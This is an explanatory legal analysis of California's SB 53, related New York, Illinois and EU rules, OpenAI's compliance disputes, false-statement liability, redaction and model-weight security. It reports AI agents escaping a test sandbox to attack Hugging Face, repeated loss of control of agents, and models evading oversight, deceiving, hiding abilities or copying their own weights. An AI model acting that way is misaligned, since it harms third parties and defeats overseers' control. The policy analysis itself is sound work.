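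*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the safeguards at issue as meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. The Midas Project argued that the "High" rating was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

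OpenAI also conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said that if the rules had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

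Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, applying it is difficult because the company has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. To settle the matter, a court would have to interpret the framework and then decide how far to defer to the company's judgement about its own model.

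The second decision is harder. If courts defer completely, a developer can escape almost any conditional promise by finding that the condition was not met. If they don't defer at all, judges will have to decide technical questions that experts disagree on. A sensible middle course would be to ask whether the company made the judgement before the release, followed the process its framework describes, and relied on evidence that could reasonably support it. OpenAI says the model went through its full testing and governance process, so it would probably prefer that standard to a close reading of the text.

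The Attorney General's office told *Fortune*, which published Nolan's article, that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI's reply would have settled the matter under a purely voluntary framework, but SB 53 lets the Attorney General reject that reply and ask a court to decide.

### The freedom to amend

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He summarized the requirement as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". A company can change its plan whenever it likes, as long as it follows the version in force. If OpenAI had rewritten the disputed passage before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker case.

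Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It does not need anyone's approval, even for a change that weakens the framework. Neither act defines "material" or sets a standard for the justification, so a developer could apparently justify dropping a test by stating truthfully that its competitors do not run it.

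The law sets a low minimum for a revised framework, which must still cover all ten statutory subjects. A developer can therefore replace a demanding section on safeguards with a weak one, but cannot delete the section.

The 30 days appear to run from the change, so a developer's published framework may be out of date for up to 30 days. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside test done before every release. On 1 March management removes the promise. On 2 March the company releases a model without the test, and on 31 March it publishes the new framework with a paragraph explaining that outside tests take too long. It has met the publication deadline, but it is less clear whether it has met the duty to follow its framework, because the version on its website on 2 March still contained the promise. The Attorney General could argue that the act requires a developer to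 publish and comply with the same document, so the old version remained binding until the new one appeared. I think that is the better reading, but a cautious developer would avoid the question by publishing the new framework before releasing the model.

Some voluntary rules for changing a framework were stricter. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its board to approve changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and committed the company to updating the public document before putting any change into effect. The statutes require neither step, but they do require a framework to describe how the developer will revisit and update it. A company that puts a rule like Anthropic's in its mandated framework must therefore follow that rule, at least until it uses the same procedure to repeal it.

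A developer can also write flexibility into the framework from the start. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment and meets other conditions. If a mandated framework contains such a clause, a company that uses the clause properly complies with the framework without having to amend it.

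The EU Code gives the regulator more detail about changes to a framework. Signatories must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of each update within five business days of confirming it, with a changelog explaining what changed and why. Their periodic reviews must also record any times they did not follow the framework, and the reasons. California does not require companies to list their own lapses.

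The American rule mainly prevents a developer from weakening its commitments quietly. Having to publish and defend a change makes it more embarrassing, but does not stop the developer from making it. If Anthropic's old commitment to pause had been in a mandated framework in February 2026, SB 53 would have allowed the company to drop it in much the way it did, with a public explanation.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

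California does not appear to have sued any developer under SB 53 for breaking its framework. The Midas Project made a second allegation against OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its new Astra models. This claim should be easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a document but usually can't see how it secured a model or why its experts rated the model as they did.

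By then a more serious event had drawn state officials' attention. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In August the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) warned OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

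On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it had them under control. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That sounds very much like a breach of the adherence duty, but the complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, not SB 53.

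One possible reason is that SB 53 was a poor fit. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the act did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. A claim that OpenAI failed to follow its framework would also require the published framework, not just an internal policy, to include a specific promise about how the company contains models during testing.

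The remedies may be another reason. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law, it doesn't expressly let the Attorney General seek a court order requiring a developer to change its practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants binding orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. It would take 400 proven violations by one defendant to reach SB 53's maximum fine for a single breach of a framework. But a court order is more useful than a fine to a state that wants OpenAI to test its models differently.

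OpenAI disputes the state's account. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

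The investigation has already shown that legal compulsion can reveal more than voluntary disclosure. The complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling and answering subpoenas largely with material that was already public. An Attorney General trying to prove that a company skipped a step in its framework could meet the same resistance, since the company would hold most of the evidence.

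The Unfair Competition Law may also offer private groups a way around SB 53's limits on who can sue. It prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and California courts have sometimes let private plaintiffs use it to challenge violations of statutes that they could not enforce directly. SB 53 reserves its own civil penalty for the Attorney General, but it also preserves rights and remedies under existing law. A plaintiff could therefore argue that breaking a framework is an unlawful practice and ask for an injunction instead of a fine. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which would be hard to show if a developer skipped a test and nothing went wrong.

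Four advocacy organisations have already sued under that law. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to halt further development. No company's framework would require nearly that much of it after a missed test.

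## What does liability for false statements add, and what may a developer withhold?

A developer can break its framework and admit it, or follow its framework and lie about the results. SB 53 therefore treats dishonesty as a separate violation. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* contains two prohibitions:

- No frontier developer, whatever its size, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about its management of that risk.
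- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework.

Neither prohibition is limited to official documents, so a company can break the law in a blog post or an interview as well as in a filing. The two overlap heavily because frameworks exist to manage catastrophic risk. The second mainly prevents a company from arguing that a false statement concerned only a detail. For example, if the framework requires the safety committee to approve a release, a company that falsely claims to have that approval cannot escape liability by calling it mere paperwork.

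A statement can be misleading even if every word is true. A company might announce that it tested a model for biological-weapons risk and found nothing worrying, without mentioning that it tested an early version much weaker than the one it released.

The two prohibitions don't cover every lie about risk. A lie about the risk of a cyberattack that could never cost more than $50 million falls outside the first, because that risk is too small to be catastrophic. It also falls outside the second unless it concerns compliance with the framework.

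### "Materially" and "good faith"

SB 53 does not define "materially" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Courts would probably borrow a definition from other areas of law. In securities law, for example, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. SB 53 protects no particular group of investors or buyers, so a court would have to decide whose view counts. The Legislature's findings describe mandatory reporting as a way to give the government and the public timely and accurate information, so a sensible test would be whether the error matters to a reasonable person trying to judge the catastrophic risk.

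Under that test, getting the date of an evaluation wrong by three days would rarely be material, while inventing the evaluation would be. Whether an error is material would often depend on context. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 18% of a set of dangerous questions correctly, when the true figure was 24%. If its framework requires stronger safeguards at 20%, the error hides that the model has crossed the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, the same error would probably not be material.

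SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely believes that a model is safe, but has never looked at the test results, meets only the first condition. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the exemption among several amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

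The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the defence could work. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI's assurance to Nolan that it complied with SB 53 was wrong. OpenAI could still argue that it spoke honestly and reasonably, citing the framework's ambiguous wording and its own internal review. That argument would not help against a claim under the adherence duty, which has no such exception.

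### A skipped test reported as done

Suppose a large developer's framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release. The developer skips the test, releases the model, and publishes a report stating that it completed every required evaluation. It has committed two violations, each with its own fine. It broke its duty to follow its framework when it released the model without the test, and it made a false statement when it published the report.

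Small changes to the story separate the two.

| What the developer does | Breaks the adherence duty? | Makes an unlawful false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the test and admits it | Yes | No |
| Skips the test and knowingly reports it as done | Yes | Yes |
| Skips the test, but reports it as done after reasonably relying on a faulty internal record | Yes | Probably not, because of the good-faith defence |
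| Runs the test, then reports a dangerous result as safe | Not by skipping a test | Yes |

The company could avoid the first violation by amending its framework before the release so that it no longer promised the test. The second violation would remain, because the company's claim to have run the test would still be false.

If an engineer falsified the faulty record, the report's author may have been honest, but the engineer, who also works for the company, was not. SB 53 does not settle whose good faith counts. It also does not expressly require a company to correct an honest statement that later proves wrong, although a company that repeated the statement after learning the truth would struggle to use the defence.

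### The missing penalty for smaller developers

The first prohibition covers smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 does not fine them for breaking it. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* imposes penalties only on "a large frontier developer", and the law firm Goodwin describes the Attorney General's power the same way. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a frontier model and announces that outside experts found it useless for making weapons, when no expert ever examined it. The start-up has broken SB 53 but owes no penalty under it.

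*Section 1427* of New York's General Business Law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same gap. It is unclear whether California's legislators intended the gap. The Assembly committee's list of amendments includes lighter reporting for smaller developers, but no exemption from penalties for lying.

In California, the Unfair Competition Law fills much of the gap. A legal reference chapter titled *California* explains that the law makes violations of other statutes "independently actionable". The state could therefore sue the start-up for an unlawful business practice, based on its violation of SB 53's prohibition. The state could also argue, without relying on SB 53, that the announcement was likely to deceive the public, which is enough to establish a fraudulent practice.

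The start-up might reply that legislators chose not to punish smaller developers and that courts should respect that choice. This defence looks weak because SB 53 prohibits the statement outright and preserves duties and remedies under other laws. The larger difference is the fine, which is at most $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. But California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a false claim as a separate violation, so a widely read announcement could still be expensive.

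New York can also use an older law. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-D* allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation for deceptive practices and false advertising by any firm, its agents or its employees. It fits a false claim made to customers better than one made privately to an official.

### What deception law already covered

Laws against deception applied to voluntary frameworks too. The main ones differ in what a plaintiff has to prove.

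| Law | Statements it covers | Does an honest mistake excuse the company? | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or the framework | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Attorney General, for fines against large developers |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Business statements likely to deceive the public | Generally not | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who lost money or property |
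| Federal Trade Commission Act | Material claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Generally not | Federal Trade Commission |
| Federal securities-fraud rule (Rule 10b-5) | Materially false or misleading ones connected with buying or selling securities | Yes, unless the company was reckless | Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors |

Compared with consumer-protection law, SB 53 makes it easier to hold developers liable for false statements that have little to do with selling a product, such as those in a technical report for other researchers. It also allows a much larger fine per violation than the state laws above. The Federal Trade Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, although it can order the company to stop.

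Under SB 53, unlike securities law, the state does not have to connect a false statement to a trade in securities or prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. But investors who win a securities case can recover their losses, which may far exceed $1 million, while SB 53 provides them no compensation.

SB 53's rule is also weaker than the Unfair Competition Law in one respect. Liability under the older law generally depends on whether a statement was likely to deceive, so a company with a good-faith defence under SB 53 could still lose under the Unfair Competition Law.

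States have continued to rely on general law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the dangers of ChatGPT (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, fifteen attorneys general, none from California, New York or Illinois, told OpenAI to preserve its records, including material about its public statements on the attack.

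In California's suit, the state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public of constant oversight but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. That assurance resembles a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. To win under SB 53, the state would have to connect it to a risk large enough to count as catastrophic, whereas the Unfair Competition Law sets no minimum level of risk.

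### What a developer may redact

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish, but only where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

A developer that redacts something must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a company that tested whether its model could help make a nerve agent might remove the names of the chemicals and explain that it had withheld technical details for public safety.

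Under a voluntary framework, a company could leave a passage out without giving a reason. SB 53 requires the developer to keep the original of anything it redacts, so the Attorney General could demand it in a later investigation and check whether the stated reason for the redaction was true. The law does not require anyone to approve redactions beforehand. Illinois will give its independent auditors access to the unredacted versions.

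The rule covers only information that a developer removes from a document, not information it never included. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can often omit an awkward detail by writing a shorter summary, which leaves no redaction to explain. The ban on misleading statements limits this tactic, because a summary that described five reassuring tests and omitted a sixth, alarming one could be misleading even if every sentence in it were true.

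### Is silence safer than a precise claim?

SB 53 prohibits false statements but not silence, so a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. Commenters on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about how much this matters. One thought the penalty for false statements was beneficial as long as the law also made companies say enough about catastrophic risk. Another said companies already had reasons to avoid the subject, and someone replied that those reasons could still get stronger.

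Developers have the strongest reason to stay silent when speech is optional. No law requires a chief executive to estimate in an interview how likely a model is to cause a disaster, and a frank estimate could later appear in a complaint. Vague language also offers some protection, because a claim to take safety "seriously" is harder to disprove than a claim to have run a named test on a named date. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a short, truthful answer may be enough.

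But a large developer cannot stay silent altogether, because its framework and risk summaries are mandatory. Vague statements are also risky, because a broad assurance of "rigorous testing" may mislead readers if the testing was superficial. A precise account of which version the company tested, how, and with what result is easier to check before publication. If the account still turns out to be wrong, the records of that check are good evidence for the good-faith defence.

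It is therefore fairly safe for a company to be precise about what it has already done, but precise promises about future tests are riskier because the adherence duty makes them binding. Companies are still safer withholding opinions and forecasts that no law requires, so the public may hear fewer of them.

Smaller frontier developers have the most freedom to withhold information. They must report basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a summary of catastrophic risk. If they choose to discuss that risk and lie, SB 53 sets no fine for them.

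## What must developers disclose about protecting model weights?

Most of a developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. The developer can filter dangerous requests and ban suspicious users because every request passes through its servers. Someone who steals the model weights can run a copy elsewhere without filters or monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall the copy. A few protections survive theft. For example, if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data, the stolen model will lack that knowledge at least until someone trains it on such material.

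Stealing a model can also be far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief pays only this running cost. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral AI.

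### What the weight-security item covers

Weight security is seventh on the list of ten subjects that California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act share. A large developer must describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

"Transfer" covers theft, whether a hacker copies the weights over the internet or an employee carries them out on a drive. "Modification" covers tampering, such as an intruder secretly altering a model so that it writes insecure code for certain customers. The reference to internal parties matters because an employee with legitimate access does not have to break in.

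The word "unreleased" could describe either the model or its weights. If it describes the model, the item covers only models that the public cannot use yet, which excludes the weights behind ChatGPT. If it describes the weights, the item covers every model whose weights the developer has kept to itself, including models that millions of people use through a website. The second reading makes much more sense, because theft defeats a model's safeguards whether or not the public can already use the model.

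On either reading, the item excludes weights that the developer has published for anyone to download. RAND excludes them too, because protecting one copy achieves nothing once anyone can download another. Publishing a dangerous model's weights could do as much harm as theft, but SB 53 treats publication as a form of deployment, so publication belongs in the parts of the framework about reviewing a model before release.

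Some other threats fit the wording badly:

- An intruder could use the weights without copying or changing them, for example by running an internal version of the model that has no filters. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorized "access" to weights, but the weight-security item does not.
- A model could copy its own weights to an outside computer. It is unclear whether a model counts as a "party", although the framework must separately cover models that get around oversight.
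- A competitor could ask a model a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers, a technique called distillation. RAND includes it among 38 ways of stealing or imitating a model's weights, but no weights leave the building.
- An employee could explain the company's training methods to a rival. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation, or a glimpse of a screen, can be enough to give some of these methods away.

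SB 53's biggest omission here is a minimum security standard. The item also does not require a developer to test its controls or report whether they work. A company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately, though the adherence duty would then bind the company to that description. If a framework promises that all stored weights are encrypted, one unencrypted backup breaks that promise. Illinois's auditors will check compliance from 2028, but a company that keeps a weak promise will presumably pass.

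### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five levels of company security, each based on the kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of the attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack targets at random |
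| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Skilled individuals, and capable groups that make only a moderate effort |
| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
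| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A leading state that has made one company's model a priority target |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at Level 3 also has the controls for Levels 1 and 2. At Level 2, the company keeps weights only on servers, never on staff laptops, and monitors every copy on its network. At Level 3, it also gives fewer people access and requires them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. At Level 4, it isolates the weights, bans personal devices near them, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave.

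That last control works because the weights are so large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware allows only one megabyte per second to leave the secure system. Copying the whole model would take about 23 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing.

A company at Level 2 would have little to write about SB 53's "internal parties", because RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats at that level, though it calls them one of the biggest remaining risks. Level 5 is even harder to meet. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes attackers with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

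The levels are useful for reading a framework, although RAND did not intend them as a legal standard and SB 53 does not refer to them. A company that writes "we aim to stop cybercrime syndicates but not foreign intelligence services" gives readers a fairly clear idea of its goal, whereas "we use strong encryption" could describe several levels.

### How voluntary frameworks tie security to capability

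Voluntary frameworks tend to strengthen security as models become more capable, because a model that can help build a biological weapon needs more protection than one that can barely write a working program. SB 53 has a general requirement that developers explain how they apply safeguards based on test results, but its item on weights does not tie security to those results, so a developer could describe the same security for every model.

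Google DeepMind links security to model capability most explicitly. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's Level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends Level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and Level 4 for models that can fully automate it. The last group gets the highest level because a thief could use those models to build better ones.

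Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also reserves its strictest recommendations for models that can automate research. Version 3.0 recommends that developers protect these models even from teams backed by leading states, which would probably require security at about Level 4, and from malicious insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over which outside applications staff can install.

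Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations, or the policy's other industry-wide ones, by itself. Its own security plans include ambitious research and central logs of all critical AI development work. AI systems would search the logs for signs of theft or sabotage.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out security controls for models with "High" capability but does not use RAND's levels. It defers the standard for "Critical" models.

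Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of the three companies' security is good enough. Google DeepMind and Anthropic express their highest security levels as recommendations, and OpenAI has not finished its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and found similar problems across the AI industry. The median score for safeguards, including protection against theft, was 21%. Companies often promised to develop measures instead of specifying them in advance.

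### The EU Code's security goal

The EU Code comes closest to a legal standard for protecting weights. Under Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". Protection is adequate if it keeps the systemic risks from theft and unauthorised access or release at an acceptable level.

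Each signatory must first define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must always include "non-state external threats" and insiders. The Code defines the first group as a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models that steal their own weights, while SB 53 leaves open whether they count. Together, the two groups come close to the attackers at RAND's Level 3.

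A signatory must add to the goal any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. If it expects a foreign intelligence service to want a model, it must include that service.

The Code then lists controls in an appendix, under five headings:

- General security includes multi-factor authentication, prompt software updates and filters for suspicious email.
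- Protection of stored weights includes a register of every device that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and encryption.
- Control of software access includes a review at least every six months of who can reach the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave.
- Protection against insiders includes background checks, sandboxes (isolated environments that keep a model from reaching other systems), and checks for tampering with training data.
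- Assurance includes red-teaming, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and integrity tests for staff. Companies without enough expertise of their own must also get independent reviews.

A signatory can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office. It can also phase in the controls as a model becomes more capable. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, also requires the framework to outline in advance the security measures needed for each tier of risk.

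The Code sets a minimum level of attacker that developers must guard against, lists controls and requires some testing, none of which SB 53 does. It still leaves a lot to the company's judgment, since several of the controls apply only "as appropriate". It also exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model with freely downloadable weights. This is sensible, because a thief could download the better model instead. But the exemption does not explain how to compare the two when a model is worse than the open model at most tasks but better at designing viruses.

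Under the Code, the public may learn less than the regulator. A signatory's report to the AI Office must describe its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal. It must also include any available reports from outside security reviewers, subject to confidentiality. The signatory has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out anything that would weaken security if published. California requires much less detail, but developers must publish it.

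### What the published frameworks disclose

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its mandated framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate second document; it kept its Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers security in two pages.

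According to those pages, OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and protects them with multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. It limits the rate of access to the weights, screens employees and contractors, and monitors for unusual activity. It also uses red teams and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into its systems.

The controls appear under four headings that match four of the five headings in the Code's appendix almost word for word, so Europe's more detailed rules have probably shaped what developers disclose in California.

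OpenAI names insiders as a threat but does not name any class of outside attacker or give a RAND level, so a public reader cannot tell whether the controls are meant to stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or neither. The Code requires a Security Goal that identifies the attackers, so OpenAI may have included this in the fuller version for the AI Office. The public document has no marked redactions, which suggests that OpenAI kept sensitive details out by writing a general description from the start.

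OpenAI does cite its certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and its SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside firm checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Both are common among ordinary software companies. They are good evidence that OpenAI has an organised security programme that outsiders have examined, but they do not test whether it could stop a determined state from stealing its weights.

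Some of the wording is firm enough to enforce. OpenAI writes that it encrypts weights, which an investigator could check. But it also writes that granting someone access "may be monitored and logged", which it could satisfy without logging anything. A sentence about insiders is probably the closest the document comes to a specific promise about containment: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Egress is the flow of data out of a system. If OpenAI has not changed that sentence since May, it was already in the framework when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Even so, OpenAI could argue that it did use a sandbox, which failed, that "by default" allows exceptions, and that the framework covers internal models only in some cases.

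In its announcement of the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic says only that the document covers how it protects model weights. Its voluntary policies have been more specific about attackers. In May 2025 the company applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 and published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on how it had done so. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that the ASL-3 security standard clearly defined which attackers were in scope. The standard covered criminal hacker groups, for example, but not states that targeted Anthropic with novel attacks. It also required Anthropic to document its compliance when it ran models on other companies' computers.

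METR's template shows how a mandated framework could include similar information. In an early version, the template's imaginary company promised security that met "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stricter requirements for riskier models. By August 2025, after the final EU Code came out, the summary in METR (2025) called for measures "designed to protect against threat actors" and no longer gave a level. A company that follows the Code can still name a level, but neither the Code nor SB 53 requires it.

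### Would more disclosure help thieves?

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of their security secret. A thief could use information about which staff can access the weights, where the backups are, which monitoring product the company uses and which known flaws remain unfixed. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences. SB 53 lets developers redact such details to protect their cybersecurity.

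A general description of security measures reveals much less than a detailed one. Any competent attacker already assumes that a leading AI company encrypts its weights and uses multi-factor authentication, and RAND has published long lists of recommended controls. Many of these controls work even when the attacker knows about them. For example, a thief who knows that data can leave at only one megabyte per second still has to wait 23 days to copy the weights. Security engineers generally prefer such defences because those that depend on secrecy fail if the secret gets out.

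A company's actual security level is the hardest case. A company that admitted it could not stop a foreign intelligence service would show such services that an attack was worth trying, although capable ones can already probe its defences and probably assume that most companies are vulnerable. The admission would mainly inform the public, legislators and customers, who cannot test those defences. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave her own estimate of companies' security levels because they had not stated them publicly.

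Even a detailed description is weak evidence that the security works, because a company can encrypt its weights and still leave the key where an intruder will find it. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do. It would be better for developers to publish which attackers they aim to stop and the overall conclusion of an independent test, and to give the technical findings only to a regulator. The EU Code includes some of this but does not require companies to publish the test's conclusion.

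Regulators of other dangerous industries have gone further than requiring disclosure. In a separate study, RAND examined how regulators enforce security standards in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four essentials: capable institutions, security requirements, compliance checks, and enforcement. SB 53 provides for enforcement, but it holds developers only to the security measures they chose to write down, and it has no routine compliance checks.

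### When must a developer report a theft?

Under the American statutes, a developer that discovers the theft of its most dangerous model may have no duty to tell the state. The first kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration (unauthorized transfer) of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". If thieves copy the weights and nobody gets hurt, this part of the definition does not apply.

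Waiting for an injury before reporting a theft defeats much of the purpose of reporting. The state could do the most right after the theft, when police might still find the thieves and hospitals or laboratories could prepare for an attack. The developer may also never learn of the injury. Its monitoring doesn't cover the stolen copy, so it might have no way to connect a death in another country with a theft six months earlier.

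Theft can also be reportable under the second kind of incident, harm from a catastrophic risk. If no one is injured, this kind of incident requires both more than $1 billion in property damage and one of the listed kinds of model behaviour.

California's whistleblower protections, which are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, use a wider definition. There, a weight theft counts if it results in death, injury, or "damage to, or loss of, property", with no minimum amount of property damage or loss. The chapter also covers all foundation models, not just frontier models.

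| What follows the theft of a frontier model's weights | Must the developer report it to the state? | Does it meet the whistleblower chapter's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that anyone can detect | No | Arguably, if the theft itself damages the developer's property |
| Thieves use the model to steal $10 million from bank customers | No | Yes |
| An attack with the model shuts down a hospital, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes |
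| The model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage | Yes, as harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes |

The first row is uncertain because the developer still has its own copy of the weights. It has lost their secrecy, which is valuable, but a fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

The chapter uses the wider definition only to determine which employees count as managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and so are eligible for protection. It does not expand the duty to report. An engineer who works to prevent thefts that would cause financial losses but no deaths therefore qualifies. She still needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. She could probably meet the first condition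 if the company concealed the theft of a model that could help make biological weapons, but she might meet neither if the stolen model were much weaker.

The EU Code treats the exfiltration of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if no one has been injured. This applies whether a person took the weights or the model moved them itself.

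Some developers have supported stricter American rules. Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law in June that would count any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is harmed. In August, OpenAI asked California to add stronger cybersecurity rules to SB 53 and to require monitoring of models during training and testing, before release, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026).

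## What do the laws require for models used only inside the company?

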